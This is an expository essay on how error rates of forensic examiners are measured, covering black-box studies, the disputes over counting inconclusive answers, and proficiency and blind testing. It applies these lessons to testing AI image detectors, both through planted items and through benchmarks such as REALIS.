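A gun leaves marks on the bullets and cartridge cases it fires, and examiners compare these marks to decide whether two came from the same weapon. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, tested 173 American volunteers on 8,640 comparisons. To make the task hard, they used steel ammunition, which takes marks less readily than brass, and included many pistols whose barrels and slides were made one after another.

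The published false-identification rates are 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. For false exclusions they are 2.87% and 1.87%. These figures come from a statistical model that lets each examiner have a different error rate, and the raw percentages are close to them. Ten of the 173 examiners made all 20 false identifications of bullets. The worst of them declared a match in 4 of 18 sets from different guns. The raw counts also show how often examiners declined to choose:

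| Items compared | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 |
| Bullets, different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 1,056 | 339 | 25 |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 26 | 1,434 | 1,375 |

On bullets from different guns, 65% of the answers were inconclusive. The raw false-identification rate is 0.7% (20 of 2,842) with those answers in the denominator and 2.0% (20 of 981) without them. Counting every inconclusive as an error raises the figure to 66%, though it is then no longer strictly a false-identification rate.

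The argument for penalising inconclusives is that the item has a right answer and the examiner did not give it. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* points out that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" every time makes no mistakes. Others can object that some bullets carry too few marks for anyone to decide, and that penalising "I can't tell" encourages guessing.

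Poor marks seem to explain only some of the inconclusive results in the firearms test. If examiners chose "inconclusive" only when the marks were poor, they should have chosen it about equally often for same-gun and different-gun pairs, since the guns and ammunition were of the same types. They chose it for 65% of bullet pairs from different guns and 20% of pairs from the same gun. Laboratory policy may explain part of the difference, because 7% of the examiners worked under rules against excluding a gun on individual marks alone. Whatever the reason, an inconclusive result in this test was about three times as likely when the bullets came from different guns, so a jury that treats "inconclusive" as neutral would overlook some evidence in the suspect's favour.

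Monson and colleagues argue that their error rates may be an upper bound for casework, because real specimens are generally easier. Examiners also worked without the second checks that many laboratories use. On the other hand, the participants may have been more careful than their colleagues. Of the 256 people who had expressed interest, those who stayed were willing to do a great deal of unpaid comparison work. They also knew that someone would mark their answers.

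### Handwriting

Handwriting examination is closer to judging authenticity, since the question is often whether a person wrote a document that bears their name. For *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues recruited 86 practising examiners and asked each to examine 100 sets of handwriting over about ten months. Each set contained one questioned sample, usually about half a page long, and up to five samples from a known writer. The writers wrote naturally, so the test contained no deliberate forgeries, and it did not include signatures. For the sets in which the questioned sample came from a different writer, the researchers used software, laypeople and their own examiners to find people with similar handwriting, and included ten pairs of twins.

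Examiners answered on a five-step scale. The last column below divides the share for one writer by the share for two, which gives the likelihood ratio in favour of a single writer:

| Conclusion | Same writer | Different writers | Likelihood ratio (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by this person | 54.0% | 3.1% | 17 |
| Probably written | 34.3% | 4.8% | 7 |
| No conclusion | 8.5% | 14.7% | 0.6 |
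| Probably not written | 2.1% | 47.8% | 0.04 |
| Not written | 1.1% | 29.6% | 0.04 |

A definite "written" was stronger evidence than "probably written", but only by a factor of about two and a half. On the "not written" side of the scale, the definite and qualified verdicts were almost equally strong evidence. These ratios are averages over writers with similar handwriting and would be different for easier material.

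Nearly half of the examiners (42 of 86) made at least one definite false identification, but eight examiners made 61 of the 114 such errors. The error rate was 8.7% for twins' writing and 2.5% for everyone else's. One pair of twins led to 23 false "written" verdicts, counting repeat presentations. The examiners rated 19 of those 23 comparisons easy or very easy and none difficult, so their confidence would not have revealed the errors.

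Training affected how readily examiners gave definite conclusions. Those who had less than two years of formal training, had trained themselves, or had testified before finishing their training did so 60% of the time, compared with 35% for the others. The less trained group made more correct identifications and more false ones, as one would expect from people using a lower threshold. Their "written" conclusions were right 89.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the better trained group.

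Repeatability was lower than for fingerprints, partly because the scale had more steps. Examiners gave exactly the same answer on a second viewing 68% of the time, and two examiners gave exactly the same answer only 40% of the time. Most of these disagreements were about the strength of the conclusion. Two examiners reached opposite definite conclusions, "written" and "not written", in only 1.2% of pairings. Unlike in the fingerprint study, examiners repeated some false identifications. They made 20 on sets that they later saw again and repeated eight, seven of which involved twins.

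### The dispute over the handwriting error rate

The study's 3.1% drew a critical letter from the psychologist Jeff Kukucka. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, recalculated the rate in three steps:

| Method | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 114 / 3,713 | 3.1% |
| Leave out "no conclusion" | 114 / 3,166 | 3.6% |
| Also count "probably written" as an error | (114 + 147) / 3,166 | 8.2% |
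| Also keep only examiners who finished every set | 217 / 2,388 | 9.1% |

The first step removes 547 "no conclusion" answers from the denominator. Kukucka argues that keeping them treats them as correct. In their *Reply to Kukucka* (2022), Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues respond that they count these answers as neither right nor wrong. Including them lowers both the rate of correct conclusions and the rate of errors, and the study's appendix already gives the rate without them.

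Both rates are legitimate. A comparison of two people's writing has a 3.1% chance of ending in a definite false identification, or 3.6% if the examiner offers some opinion. The 3.6% figure is a hybrid, because its denominator includes the "probably not" verdicts while its numerator leaves out the wrong "probably written" ones. Of the definite verdicts on different-writer sets, about 9.4% were wrong (114 of roughly 1,210).

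Kukucka's second step rests on the claim that jurors give "probably written" as much weight as a definite conclusion. The authors reply that the two cited studies do not support this, and that examiners use the levels precisely to convey different strengths of evidence. The likelihood ratios support a middle position. "Probably written" was weaker evidence than "written", so a single total hides a real distinction. But with a ratio of about 7 it was still substantial evidence, and a wrong "probably written" could harm an innocent writer. Counting both in one total is reasonable if the total is clearly labeled as including both.

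However, the arithmetic in this step is wrong. The study's 4.8% of 3,713 is nearly 180 wrong "probably written" verdicts, not the 147 that Kukucka gives. The study's corrected rate is 9.3%, which is higher than Kukucka's.

The third step adds little. Kukucka wrote that many examiners had declined to compare some sets, which casework does not allow. According to the reply, participants could not choose which sets to complete, and the researchers had arranged the order so that even a half-finished test would be representative. Examiners could still stop early, and those who stopped might differ from those who finished. But the finishers' error rate of 9.1% is slightly below the corrected 9.3% for everyone, so there is no sign that dropouts made the overall result look better. That comparison would change if the finishers' 217 errors reflect the same undercount of "probably written" verdicts.

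Kukucka describes the result as one wrongful implication "out of every 11 judgments". That figure counts only judgements on different-writer sets, so it doesn't mean that one in 11 identifications was false. In this test, 6.9% of "written" verdicts and 15.4% of "probably written" verdicts were wrong. Those percentages would change with a different mix of sets; here, 44% of the assigned sets had a single writer.

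The two sides also disagree about how much protection a second examiner gives. Hicklin and colleagues found that when one examiner wrongly said "written", another examiner given the same set made the same error only 7.9% of the time, so a second opinion should catch most such errors. Kukucka replies that this works only if the second examiner doesn't know the first one's answer, and that such blind checks are rare in practice.

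### Answers that examiners never gave

Leaving an item unanswered is different from calling it inconclusive, which is a result that a laboratory can report. An examiner may leave an item blank because they ran out of time, lost interest or found it too hard, and in casework somebody would still have to deal with it.

Khan and Carriquiry examined how unanswered items could affect an error rate, using a 2021 test of palm-print examiners by Eldridge and colleagues. Of 328 people who enrolled, 226 answered at least one item. Each should have judged 22 pairs of prints from different palms, for a total of 4,972, but they gave usable answers to 2,560, including inconclusives. Twelve of those answers were false identifications, a rate of 0.5%, which the original study reported as 0.4%.

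That calculation takes no account of the 2,412 blanks, which here include prints that an examiner judged to be of no value. It is safe only if examiners would have done about as well on those items as on the ones they answered. Khan and Carriquiry built one model that makes this assumption and another that doesn't. In the second model, an examiner has a chance p of being wrong about an item, answers a fraction a of the items that they would get right, and answers a fraction b of those that they would get wrong. The chance of a blank is then

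(1 − p)(1 − a) + p(1 − b)

If b is much smaller than a, many would-be errors are left blank and so go uncounted. The model lets all three quantities vary between examiners and estimates them from the pattern of blanks and observed mistakes. If examiners are equally likely to answer whether or not they would be right, the estimated error rate stays at 0.5%. If they are not, the estimate rises to 8.4% with inconclusives counted as correct, and to 28.4% with inconclusives treated as blanks.

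According to the fitted values for the 8.4% version, examiners on average answer about 60% of the items they would get right and about 1% of those they would get wrong. An error rate of 8.4% on 4,972 items is about 418 errors. The submitted answers contained only 12 errors, so roughly 406 must be among the 2,412 blanks, an error rate of about 17% on those items. In the 28.4% version, examiners would have been wrong on about 44% of the items they left blank or called inconclusive, which is close to the rate expected from guessing.

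The results give only weak support for such strong self-censorship. All 12 errors came from examiners who had decided most of their items, which Khan and Carriquiry read as a sign that others were avoiding items they might get wrong. But people who answer more items also have more chances to err, and only eight people made the errors. The two researchers could not test the assumption item by item because the team that ran the study had declined to release information about the unanswered items. Khan and Carriquiry believe, but cannot show, that this information would lower their estimates, even though their abstract says the rate "could actually be at least 8.4%".

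The 28.4% estimates how often examiners would be wrong if they had to choose between identification and exclusion on every pair, including those they would normally decline. Casework rarely requires that choice, and an innocent suspect is not accused because an examiner declined a comparison. The estimate is useful as a warning that the reported rate is reliable only if the comparisons left blank resemble those answered. Khan and Carriquiry recommend giving courts the results of both models, which here means a range from 0.5% to at least 8.4%.

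Their analysis also suggests that an "inconclusive" result depends partly on the examiner, not just on the quality of the print. When one palm-print examiner called an item inconclusive, another examiner of the same item reached a decision 61% of the time.

### Genuine and simulated signatures

In most of these tests, examiners judge whether two items share a source. Signature studies are closer to an AI verifier's task because examiners must tell genuine signatures from imitations. Kam, Gummadidala and colleagues (2001), in *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners*, gave professionals and laypeople six signatures known to come from one person and six questioned ones. The participants did not know how many of the questioned signatures were genuine.

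| Group | Misses (imitation called genuine) | False alarms (genuine signature called an imitation) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional examiners | 0.49% | 7.05% |
| Laypeople | 6.47% | 26.1% |

The professionals did much better on both counts, and paying the laypeople under three different incentive schemes made no significant difference to their results. The professionals' false alarm rate was about 14 times their miss rate. A miss here means calling an imitation genuine, which amounts to a false identification, so these errors follow the same pattern as the fingerprint results.

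As a result, the two verdicts differ greatly in strength. With a false alarm rate of 7.05%, an examiner's "not genuine" has a likelihood ratio of at most about 14. If 1% of the signatures were imitations, a "not genuine" verdict would be right only about 12% of the time. A "genuine" verdict could lower the odds of an imitation by a factor of up to about 190. People usually send examiners signatures that are already in dispute, so the real share of imitations is probably much higher than 1%. But a bank that checked every cheque this way would wrongly reject many good ones.

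Other tests show how much such rates depend on the material. In *Simulation Detection in Handwritten Documents by Forensic Document Examiners* (2015), a small test of longer writing, 19 professionals never called a genuine document a simulation. In *How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability*, Scurich, Angel and colleagues (2024) gave 45 examiners from nine countries nine comparisons each. Examiners did worst on the simplest signatures, where their sensitivity was 65%, their specificity was 73%, and they did no better than novices. For signatures of medium complexity, sensitivity was 79% and specificity 95%. The researchers did not intend these figures as estimates of error in casework.

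The same study included disguised signatures, which people write unnaturally, for example so they can later deny having signed. Examiners recognised only 11% of them. A disguised signature is the signer's own but looks like a forgery, so it resembles the reversal attacks that make a genuine photograph look synthetic. A test that contains only undisguised originals and imitations can't measure how a verifier handles such cases.

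Inconclusive answers also complicate comparisons between professionals and novices. The guide to measuring expert performance describes a test by Bird and colleagues on genuine and disguised handwriting. Professionals were right on 73% of trials, wrong on 4% and inconclusive on 23%. Novices were right on 80%, wrong on 12% and inconclusive on 8%. Novices were right more often overall, but when they gave a conclusive answer, professionals were right about 95% of the time and novices 87%. The guide notes that a researcher could tell novices to answer only when they were extremely confident. Caution alone might therefore explain the professionals' lower error rate, and a fair comparison would have to separate caution from skill.

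### What to count when testing an AI verifier

AI verifiers also leave items unanswered. A file may be too large or in the wrong format, a service may time out, a language model may refuse to give an opinion, and some products return "uncertain". Suppose a detector receives 1,000 genuine photographs. It fails to process 60, calls 240 uncertain, calls 693 genuine and calls 7 fake. It has wrongly flagged 0.7% of all the photographs, or 1.0% of those it gave a verdict on, and a vendor could quote either figure as the false alarm rate. Testers should publish all four counts, and the same four for fakes, so that readers can calculate the rate they need.

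The counts for fakes also show whether an "uncertain" result is evidence either way. If the same detector is uncertain about only 80 of 1,000 fakes, then "uncertain" is three times as probable for a genuine photograph as for a fake, so it points towards a genuine photograph, much as "inconclusive" pointed towards different guns. If the detector can't process 300 of the fakes because they come in a new video format, its miss rate among the files it did process is a poor guide to how many fakes would get past it.

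Blanks are easier to investigate in tests of software than in tests of people. Testers can convert a rejected file, resubmit it and check whether the verdict is right, whereas Khan and Carriquiry had to model what absent examiners would have said. Testers should report these second attempts separately, because an ordinary user may give up after the first error message. They can also submit the same file several times to measure repeatability, which matters most for language models, whose answers may vary between runs.

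An overall rate also doesn't show where the errors fall. In the human studies, a few examiners or a few pairs of twins accounted for a large share of the mistakes. A detector's false alarms may likewise come mostly from one phone camera or editing program, in which case a photographer who uses it faces a much higher risk of a false alarm than the average suggests. Readers can discover this only if the testers publish a record for every file, including failures, with the file's true status, source and history, the tool's version, the raw score and the verdict.

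Hicklin and colleagues published all 7,196 handwriting responses, and *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) describes a similar release for the newer fingerprint study. With such data, a critic can recalculate an error rate under different rules, and others can check the arithmetic. Item-level results for two detectors on the same files would also show how often both misjudge the same file, which can't be calculated from their separate error rates. Testers who worry that developers will train on the files can publish the results without the files.

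## Proficiency tests and blind tests in forensic laboratories

Black-box studies measure the performance of volunteers from many laboratories, but a court usually needs to know how well one laboratory does its everyday work. Proficiency tests and blind tests are two established ways to find out. A proficiency test is a periodic exercise with known answers, and examiners nearly always know they are being tested. In a blind test, someone adds an invented case to the examiner's normal work, and the examiner believes it is real.

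### What a pass shows

Laboratories use proficiency tests to find staff who fall below a minimum standard, and accreditation bodies require them. In *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, Scurich and Albright (2026) write that examiners also cite their test results in court as proof of expertise, although the tests were not designed for that purpose. They compare a proficiency test to the calibration of an instrument. Kitchen scales that misread a known weight are useless, but scales that read it correctly may still misread other weights.

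A pass is stronger evidence that an examiner is good when fewer weak examiners would also pass. Suppose that 99% of good examiners and 95% of weak ones pass an easy test. A pass then multiplies the odds that an examiner is good by only 1.04 (99/95), and a fail divides them by five. If 90% of good examiners and 50% of weak ones pass a harder test, a pass multiplies the odds by 1.8.

Firearms tests have mostly been easy. Collaborative Testing Services, a major commercial supplier, typically finds error rates of 1% or less. Its president once acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier, according to a 2016 government document that Scurich and Albright cite. But customers also often complain that the tests are too easy to judge anyone's ability, according to the company's *AFTE PTRC Report Statement* (2024). The company says it designed a bullet test in 2023 with these complaints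 in mind, and the test turned out harder than intended.

### The bullet test of 2023

Each set in test 23-5262 contained three reference bullets, which participants were to treat as test shots from a suspect's pistol. They had to say whether the same pistol had fired each of four other bullets, supposedly from a crime scene. The suspect's pistol had fired none of the four. Items 2, 3 and 5 came from another pistol whose barrel had the same general design. Item 4 came from a pistol with a different kind of rifling, the spiral grooving inside a barrel, so it was meant to be easy to exclude.

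The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE), the examiners' professional body, appointed a committee to investigate the results. AFTE (2024) lists the answers of 280 participants, one of whom left item 4 blank on the main answer sheet:

| Bullet | Identification (wrong) | Inconclusive | Exclusion (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 2 | 57 | 135 | 88 |
| Item 3 | 51 | 137 | 92 |
| Item 5 | 53 | 135 | 92 |
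| Item 4 | 1 | 3 | 275 |

On the three difficult bullets, 19.2% of answers were false identifications, about 48% were inconclusive and about 32% were right. Among the conclusive answers, 37% were wrong.

The errors came from 61 people, or 22% of participants, who on average misidentified 2.6 of the three bullets. Someone who got one bullet wrong usually got the others wrong too, so the 840 answers provide much less information than 840 independent ones would.

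Error rates also differed between groups. In the United States, 9.2% of participants made at least one false identification, compared with 51.2% elsewhere. The rate was 8.4% among participants who sent their results to either of two accreditation bodies, and 64% among the 50 participants whose accreditation the company could not establish. AFTE therefore strongly advises against treating the overall figure as the error rate of the profession or of any one examiner. *Report of Findings*, a review of Rhode Island's state crime laboratory, similarly attributes the error rates in published studies to the individuals who made the mistakes.

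AFTE is right that an average error rate can be unfair to a good laboratory. But a court that knows nothing about an examiner's own record has no reason to assume that the examiner is better than average. AFTE also argues that past error rates overstate future ones because laboratories investigate their errors and correct the causes. But laboratories can correct only the errors they discover, and many errors in casework are never discovered because nobody knows the correct answer.

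### Examiners' mistakes or a faulty test?

The AFTE committee found no sign that anyone had swapped samples, and no single cause of the errors. It interviewed two of the examiners who had made false identifications, received statements from two more, and surveyed participants. Of the 119 usable survey responses, 15 came from people who reported a false identification.

One examiner had compared the bullets for 32 hours over 45 days and planned to answer "inconclusive". Three days before the deadline, the laboratory changed its quality manual to say that the accreditation body treated inconclusive results on such tests as "unexpected" and required a report about them. The examiner took this to mean that only a definite answer would pass, and chose identification as the closest one. Another examiner, with about six months of independent casework, also believed that a test could not have an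 inconclusive answer.

Of the 13 survey respondents who misidentified item 2, five said they had assumed that a match must be present. The survey gave the example of someone who sees that item 4 is an obvious exclusion and infers that the other three bullets are probably matches. Five more said they had seen enough agreement in the marks. The committee suspected that some examiners had mistaken a lack of disagreement between marks for a match, because the bullets had few marks to compare.

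Scurich and Albright object that AFTE focuses on examiners' failings and plays down the test's design and the profession's habits. The two accounts overlap more than this suggests, since much of the evidence that the test sets were uneven comes from AFTE's own committee, which also told the company to tighten its quality checks. One committee member bought two sets and found that the marks were good enough for definite conclusions in only one.

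The committee also had ten sets scanned in three dimensions and scored for similarity from 0 to 1. Pairs of reference bullets from the same pistol scored between 0.16 and 0.38, and pairs from different pistols between 0.13 and 0.25. Because these ranges overlap so much, "inconclusive" was a reasonable answer for many sets. This overlap does not excuse the false identifications, because examiners who could not tell the bullets apart could have given that answer.

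The authors and AFTE differ mainly over what follows. For AFTE, the remedy is better training, clearer laboratory policies and more consistent test sets. Scurich and Albright see a deeper problem: if one gun does not leave the same marks from one shot to the next, examiners may have no sound basis for linking a bullet to it. They set out six requirements for a useful proficiency test, most of which the 2023 test failed at least in part:

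| Requirement | What happened in 2023 |
|---|---|
| The items vary enough in difficulty to separate the best examiners from the worst | Item 4 was so easy that 98% got it right |
| Every answer counts towards the score, including "inconclusive" | Nearly half the answers on the hard bullets were inconclusive, and none counted against an examiner |
| The testers define and justify their scoring rule | The company used a consensus of examiners as well as ground truth, and so accepted two answers |
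| All participants get items of similar clarity and difficulty | Some sets had much clearer marks than others |
| Participants receive no irrelevant information or cues | Some participants assumed that at least one bullet must match |
| No second examiner checks an answer while knowing what the first one said | At least two participants who made false identifications had passed such a check |

Testers can meet the second requirement without marking every inconclusive answer wrong. Scurich and Albright recommend asking examiners how confident they are in each judgement, so that testers can measure both how well examiners tell the items apart and how cautious they are. This might have helped in 2023, when the answer sheet recorded guesses and firm conclusions in the same way. In AFTE's survey, the median confidence behind the false identifications ranged from "slightly" to "somewhat" confident.

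To meet the fourth requirement, researchers have made plastic casts that reproduce a cartridge case almost exactly, so that all examiners see the same marks. Examiners still disagreed about the marks, which suggests that their judgement differed. Software testers can meet this requirement easily by sending identical copies of a file to every detector.

### How Houston plants its cases

Even in a well-designed open test, people may work differently because they know someone is checking. In a 1977 comparison, laboratories made more errors of both kinds on disguised samples than on declared ones. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, say this is still one of the few direct comparisons. They describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center, which works mainly for the city's police but is independent of them, began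 planting mock cases in 2015.

A quality division runs the programme. It does no casework and reports directly to senior management. Its staff first studied what real submissions looked like. For each mock case, they invent a name and a date of birth, choose a street address from an online map and obtain a case number from the police records system. Several police officers let the division submit requests in their names. The division tells the officer about each request, so that the officer won't be puzzled by an examiner's question and reveal the test. Staff then take the evidence to the police property room, where it receives a barcode before following the usual route to the laboratory.

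By 2018 the laboratory aimed for planted cases to equal 5% of each section's monthly output, which meant about 30 drug cases a month but only one firearms case. By the end of that year it had completed 901 blind samples, and analysts had recognised 51 of them as planted. The 901 samples include 40 firearms checks in which the second examiner knew that the procedure was a blind one. Of the remaining samples, analysts recognised about 6% overall and 11% in the drug section.

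Analysts identified these cases from small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing with their non-dominant hands. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection, and another said that a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it. Several blood samples with consecutive case numbers ended up in the same batch. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where someone using it wouldn't hold it. Anyone who correctly reports a planted case and explains the clue wins a coffee-shop gift card, and a wrong guess costs a dollar. The reward encourages analysts to report what they notice, though it may also make them more suspicious of unusual cases. The 6% is still a minimum, since an analyst can suspect a case and not report it.

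Keeping track of the correct answers is hard when examiners unpack and number the evidence themselves. If a mock firearms case involves more than one gun, staff mark the bullets and cartridge cases with an ultraviolet pen or record a distinctive feature. The ink is invisible during the examination, and staff can later check which gun fired each item. In 12 bullet comparisons, the correct answer was lost because staff had not marked the items or the ink had rubbed off.

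The answer key can also be wrong. In one drug case, the quality division expected only cocaine, but the analyst also found methamphetamine, which the division had introduced by accident. Hundl and colleagues attribute every unexpected result up to 2018 to such preparation problems. They may well be right, but the organisation under test made this judgement itself, so an outside check would carry more weight.

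Planted cases revealed faults that an examiner's conclusion alone would not show. In one case, the supervisor and the analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting a fingerprint examination of a drug package. By the time anyone noticed, the drug analysis had made that examination impossible. The laboratory then added another check. In a phone examination, an analyst captured only parts of some text messages, and the laboratory rewrote its instructions.

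The programme is still running. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *Board of Directors Meeting* (2026) papers report 4,078 blind cases over ten years and roughly 5,000 hours spent making evidence, or a little over an hour per case. Planted evidence can also end up in real systems. The Texas Forensic Science Commission (2025) recorded the laboratory's disclosure that it had accidentally uploaded two planted DNA profiles to the national DNA database.

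### What "no errors" supports

The firearms results appear in Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*. Between December 2015 and June 2021, 11 examiners completed 51 planted cases involving 570 determinations. After removing the 12 with unknown answers, the researchers had 558:

| True answer | Total | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 | 119 (31%) | 0 |
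| Different guns | 143 | 37 | 106 (74%) | 0 |
| Item unusable | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |

Examiners made no false identifications or exclusions, but 40.3% of all determinations were inconclusive. The laboratory doesn't count an inconclusive determination as an error if the firearms manager judges it technically sound. In the firearms section, the manager also helps prepare the evidence, so the people running the tests are less separate from the examiners than the programme's general design suggests.

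The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the error rate when no errors occur in n trials, but the bound depends on which trials we count. Examiners made no false identifications in 143 comparisons of items from different guns, which gives an upper bound of 2.1%. They reached a definite conclusion in only 37 of those comparisons, and counting only these raises the bound to nearly 8%. For items from the same gun, the corresponding bounds are 0.8% of all comparisons and 1.1% of definite conclusions.

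These bounds are valid only if the comparisons were independent, and they were not. One bullet could appear in several comparisons, and a single case could contain up to 41 items. If the comparisons within a case tend to be all correct or all wrong, it is more appropriate to count the 51 cases, which gives an upper bound of about 6% on the share of cases with an error. The bound would be higher for false identifications, since cases made with only one gun gave little opportunity for them.

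Even so, if Houston's examiners had made false identifications at the 19.2% rate of the 2023 test, they would almost certainly have made at least one in 143 independent comparisons. That rate would be plausible only if the 143 comparisons contained no more information than about 14 independent ones. However, the examiners may have avoided errors largely through caution. They gave a definite answer on only 13 of 72 pairs of bullets from different guns, and each time they relied on class characteristics, the features that a manufacturer gives to every gun of a model. Whenever two different guns shared those features, the examiners answered "inconclusive" for the bullets. These pairs were of the same kind as the three hard bullets in 2023, and because the examiners reached no definite conclusions on them, the Houston results cannot show how reliable such conclusions would be.

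Examiners were also about 2.4 times as likely to answer "inconclusive" for different guns as for the same gun, so that answer was some evidence in a suspect's favour, as it was in the open firearms study. Neuman and colleagues explain that an exclusion is harder to justify than an identification when two guns share a design, because worn parts or different ammunition could account for differences between the marks. They deliberately chose difficult items, so the 40.3% is not an estimate for ordinary casework.

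The results also do not show how often an examiner working alone would be wrong, because a second examiner reviewed every comparison and the laboratory scored only the answer on which the two agreed. That is still the right measure for a court that will read the laboratory's report.

The fingerprint results show why it helps to test the whole process. *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) reports on 376 prints planted in 144 cases. Examiners considered 92% of them good enough to search in a fingerprint database. When the true source was in the database, only 41.7% of searches returned a candidate list that included it. In the other searches, no examiner could have picked the right person from the list.

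Gardner and colleagues report no false identifications, although examiners did make other kinds of error. If each of the roughly 346 searchable prints was an independent chance to make a false identification, the upper bound on the false identification rate is about 0.9%. If outcomes for prints in the same case are fully dependent, only the 144 cases count as independent chances, and the bound rises to about 2%. Examiners' accuracy was related to software ratings of print quality, so the rate for poor prints may be quite different from the average.

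### Why a second examiner may not help

Blind testing hides from examiners that a case is a test, but they may still see information that suggests an answer. Contextual bias is the influence of such information, or of the expectations it creates, on a judgement that should rest on the items alone. Scurich and Albright give the example of a submission form with the request to "match these bullets to this gun". Leads from a national database that links images of cartridge cases also come with an instruction that examiners must confirm them under a microscope. Expecting a match can lower an examiner's threshold for declaring one, just as hearing about a confession can.

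A colleague's verdict is a particularly strong piece of context. In the usual procedure, called verification, a second examiner repeats the comparison and can see the first one's conclusion. Scurich and Albright describe the only study of this effect in firearms work, which European researchers based on real cases. The odds that the two examiners disagreed were five times as high when the second did not know the first one's conclusion. For example, if examiners disagreed in 4% of non-blind checks, they would disagree in about 17% of blind ones. The effect was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second.

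Nobody knew the true answers in those cases, so the study can't show whether the additional disagreements were corrections or mistakes by the blind examiners. But the result shows that the two opinions are far from independent when the second examiner knows the first verdict. Suppose a non-blind checker endorses 98% of correct identifications and 90% of false ones. The checker's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1, although a jury might think that two experts had reached the same conclusion separately.

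In the 2023 test, colleagues who knew the first examiner's conclusion approved false identifications by at least two participants. One checker agreed without discussion. The other hesitated but, like the examiner, had read the new quality manual and thought a definite answer was necessary, so examiner and checker shared a second source of error. Of the 15 survey respondents who reported false identifications, 11 said colleagues verify their answers on proficiency tests. The failure rate of verification can't be calculated from these figures, because errors that verification stopped would never have reached the answer sheet.

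Houston also runs blind verifications, in which managers hide the first examiner's notes and conclusions from the second. Eight of the first 40 led to a consultation because the examiners had reached different conclusions. The laboratory recorded only one such difference in the planted firearms cases between 2018, when its formal policy on disagreements began, and mid-2021. The two sets may differ in difficulty because managers choose which cases get a blind check, but the contrast fits the European result.

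### Planted items for an AI verifier

A newsroom that checks readers' pictures with an AI detector could run similar blind tests by planting files among real submissions. A classifier with fixed settings gives a file the same score whether or not the file is part of a test, although some language models can recognise tests. Secrecy matters more for the people who use the software, since they decide which version of a file to upload, whether to try again after an error and how to word the result. Planted files would also pass through the same messaging apps and file conversions as real submissions, which tests on clean files leave out.

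Staff who take no part in verification should make the test items and keep the answers. They need genuine material, such as photographs and recordings they have made on the phones contributors use, and fakes from current generators. They should send both by the same route. If the genuine pictures arrive as original files and the fakes through a messaging app, a detector could separate them by their compression. The mix should vary, with some batches entirely genuine and others entirely fake, so that nobody can work out one answer from the rest.

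Each item also needs a believable sender, caption, file name and time of arrival. The verification team would easily recognize a series of polished pictures from accounts created the day before as a test. Staff can record each item's submission number and true answer in a list that the team can't open, rather than putting a secret mark in the file, which compression could erase and a detector might react to.

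A small newsroom will learn about error rates slowly. If it checks 200 items a month and plants test items at Houston's 5% rate, it will run 120 tests a year. If half of the planted items are genuine and none causes a false alarm, the upper bound on the false alarm rate is about 5%. If the vendor updates the detector every three months, each version is tested on only 15 genuine items, and the bound rises to about 18%. This testing can expose serious failures and broken procedures, but it cannot confirm a false alarm rate of 1%. A platform that checks 100,000 items a month could plant 2,500 genuine ones at the same rate, and a single month without a false alarm would give a bound of about 0.1%.

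Scoring should cover every step from upload to report. In a hypothetical test with 100 planted fakes, the system rejects five because of their file format, and nobody resubmits them. The detector flags 80 of the other 95, and a human reviewer wrongly overrules it on 10 of those. The detector caught 84% of the fakes it processed, but the newsroom caught only 70% of the fakes it received. A record of each step shows whether to fix the upload system, replace the detector or retrain the reviewer. It would also show when a detector correctly finds no watermark and a reporter wrongly turns that into "verified as genuine". A similar slip seems to explain the one identification of item 4 in the bullet test, where the participant ticked "yes" but wrote that a second firearm had fired the bullet.

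For some of the planted items, the reviewer should record an opinion before seeing the detector's score. Comparing these opinions with those from the usual checks would show how often the reviewer merely follows the software. Because the true answers are known, the comparison would also show whether the additional disagreements with the software are corrections, which the European study could not determine.

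Someone with the power to stop publication must know which items are planted, since a convincing fake that passes the check might otherwise be published as news. Testers should also avoid reusing items, because a reviewer may remember them and a vendor may train the next version of its detector on the uploaded files.

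## Benchmark tests of automated detectors

Planted items test a newsroom's whole procedure, but they accumulate slowly. A benchmark is a fixed collection of labelled files, often many thousands, on which researchers can run many detectors. It is large enough to measure a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which a small newsroom could not do with planted items. It is harder to know whether the measured rate will hold for files outside the benchmark.

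### How researchers build a benchmark

A benchmark needs genuine items and fakes that differ from them only in authenticity. For *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) started with 13 million images from the web. They removed duplicates, stock pictures with visible watermarks, collages, text-heavy images and poor-quality images, which left 2.9 million. One AI model then described each remaining picture, another turned the description into a short prompt, and three or four image generators each produced a picture from that prompt. A photograph of a dog on a beach would therefore have several fake counterparts with the same subject. Without this matching, a detector could score well by recognising subject matter.

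The team then applied the same limits on brightness, complexity and quality to genuine and fake images, and kept each photograph and its counterparts together in either the training set or a test set. The finished collection has 1.43 million images and covers 42 generators. Its hardest part, REALIS-Expert, contains 60,000 genuine images and about 70,000 fakes from 16 recent generators. The team also made a distorted version of the test images by compressing, blurring, cropping or otherwise altering them, because pictures circulating online have usually gone through such changes.

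Each of these choices affects the error rates. For example, removing collages and text-heavy images makes the genuine half of the test set tidier than the pictures readers send to a newsroom.

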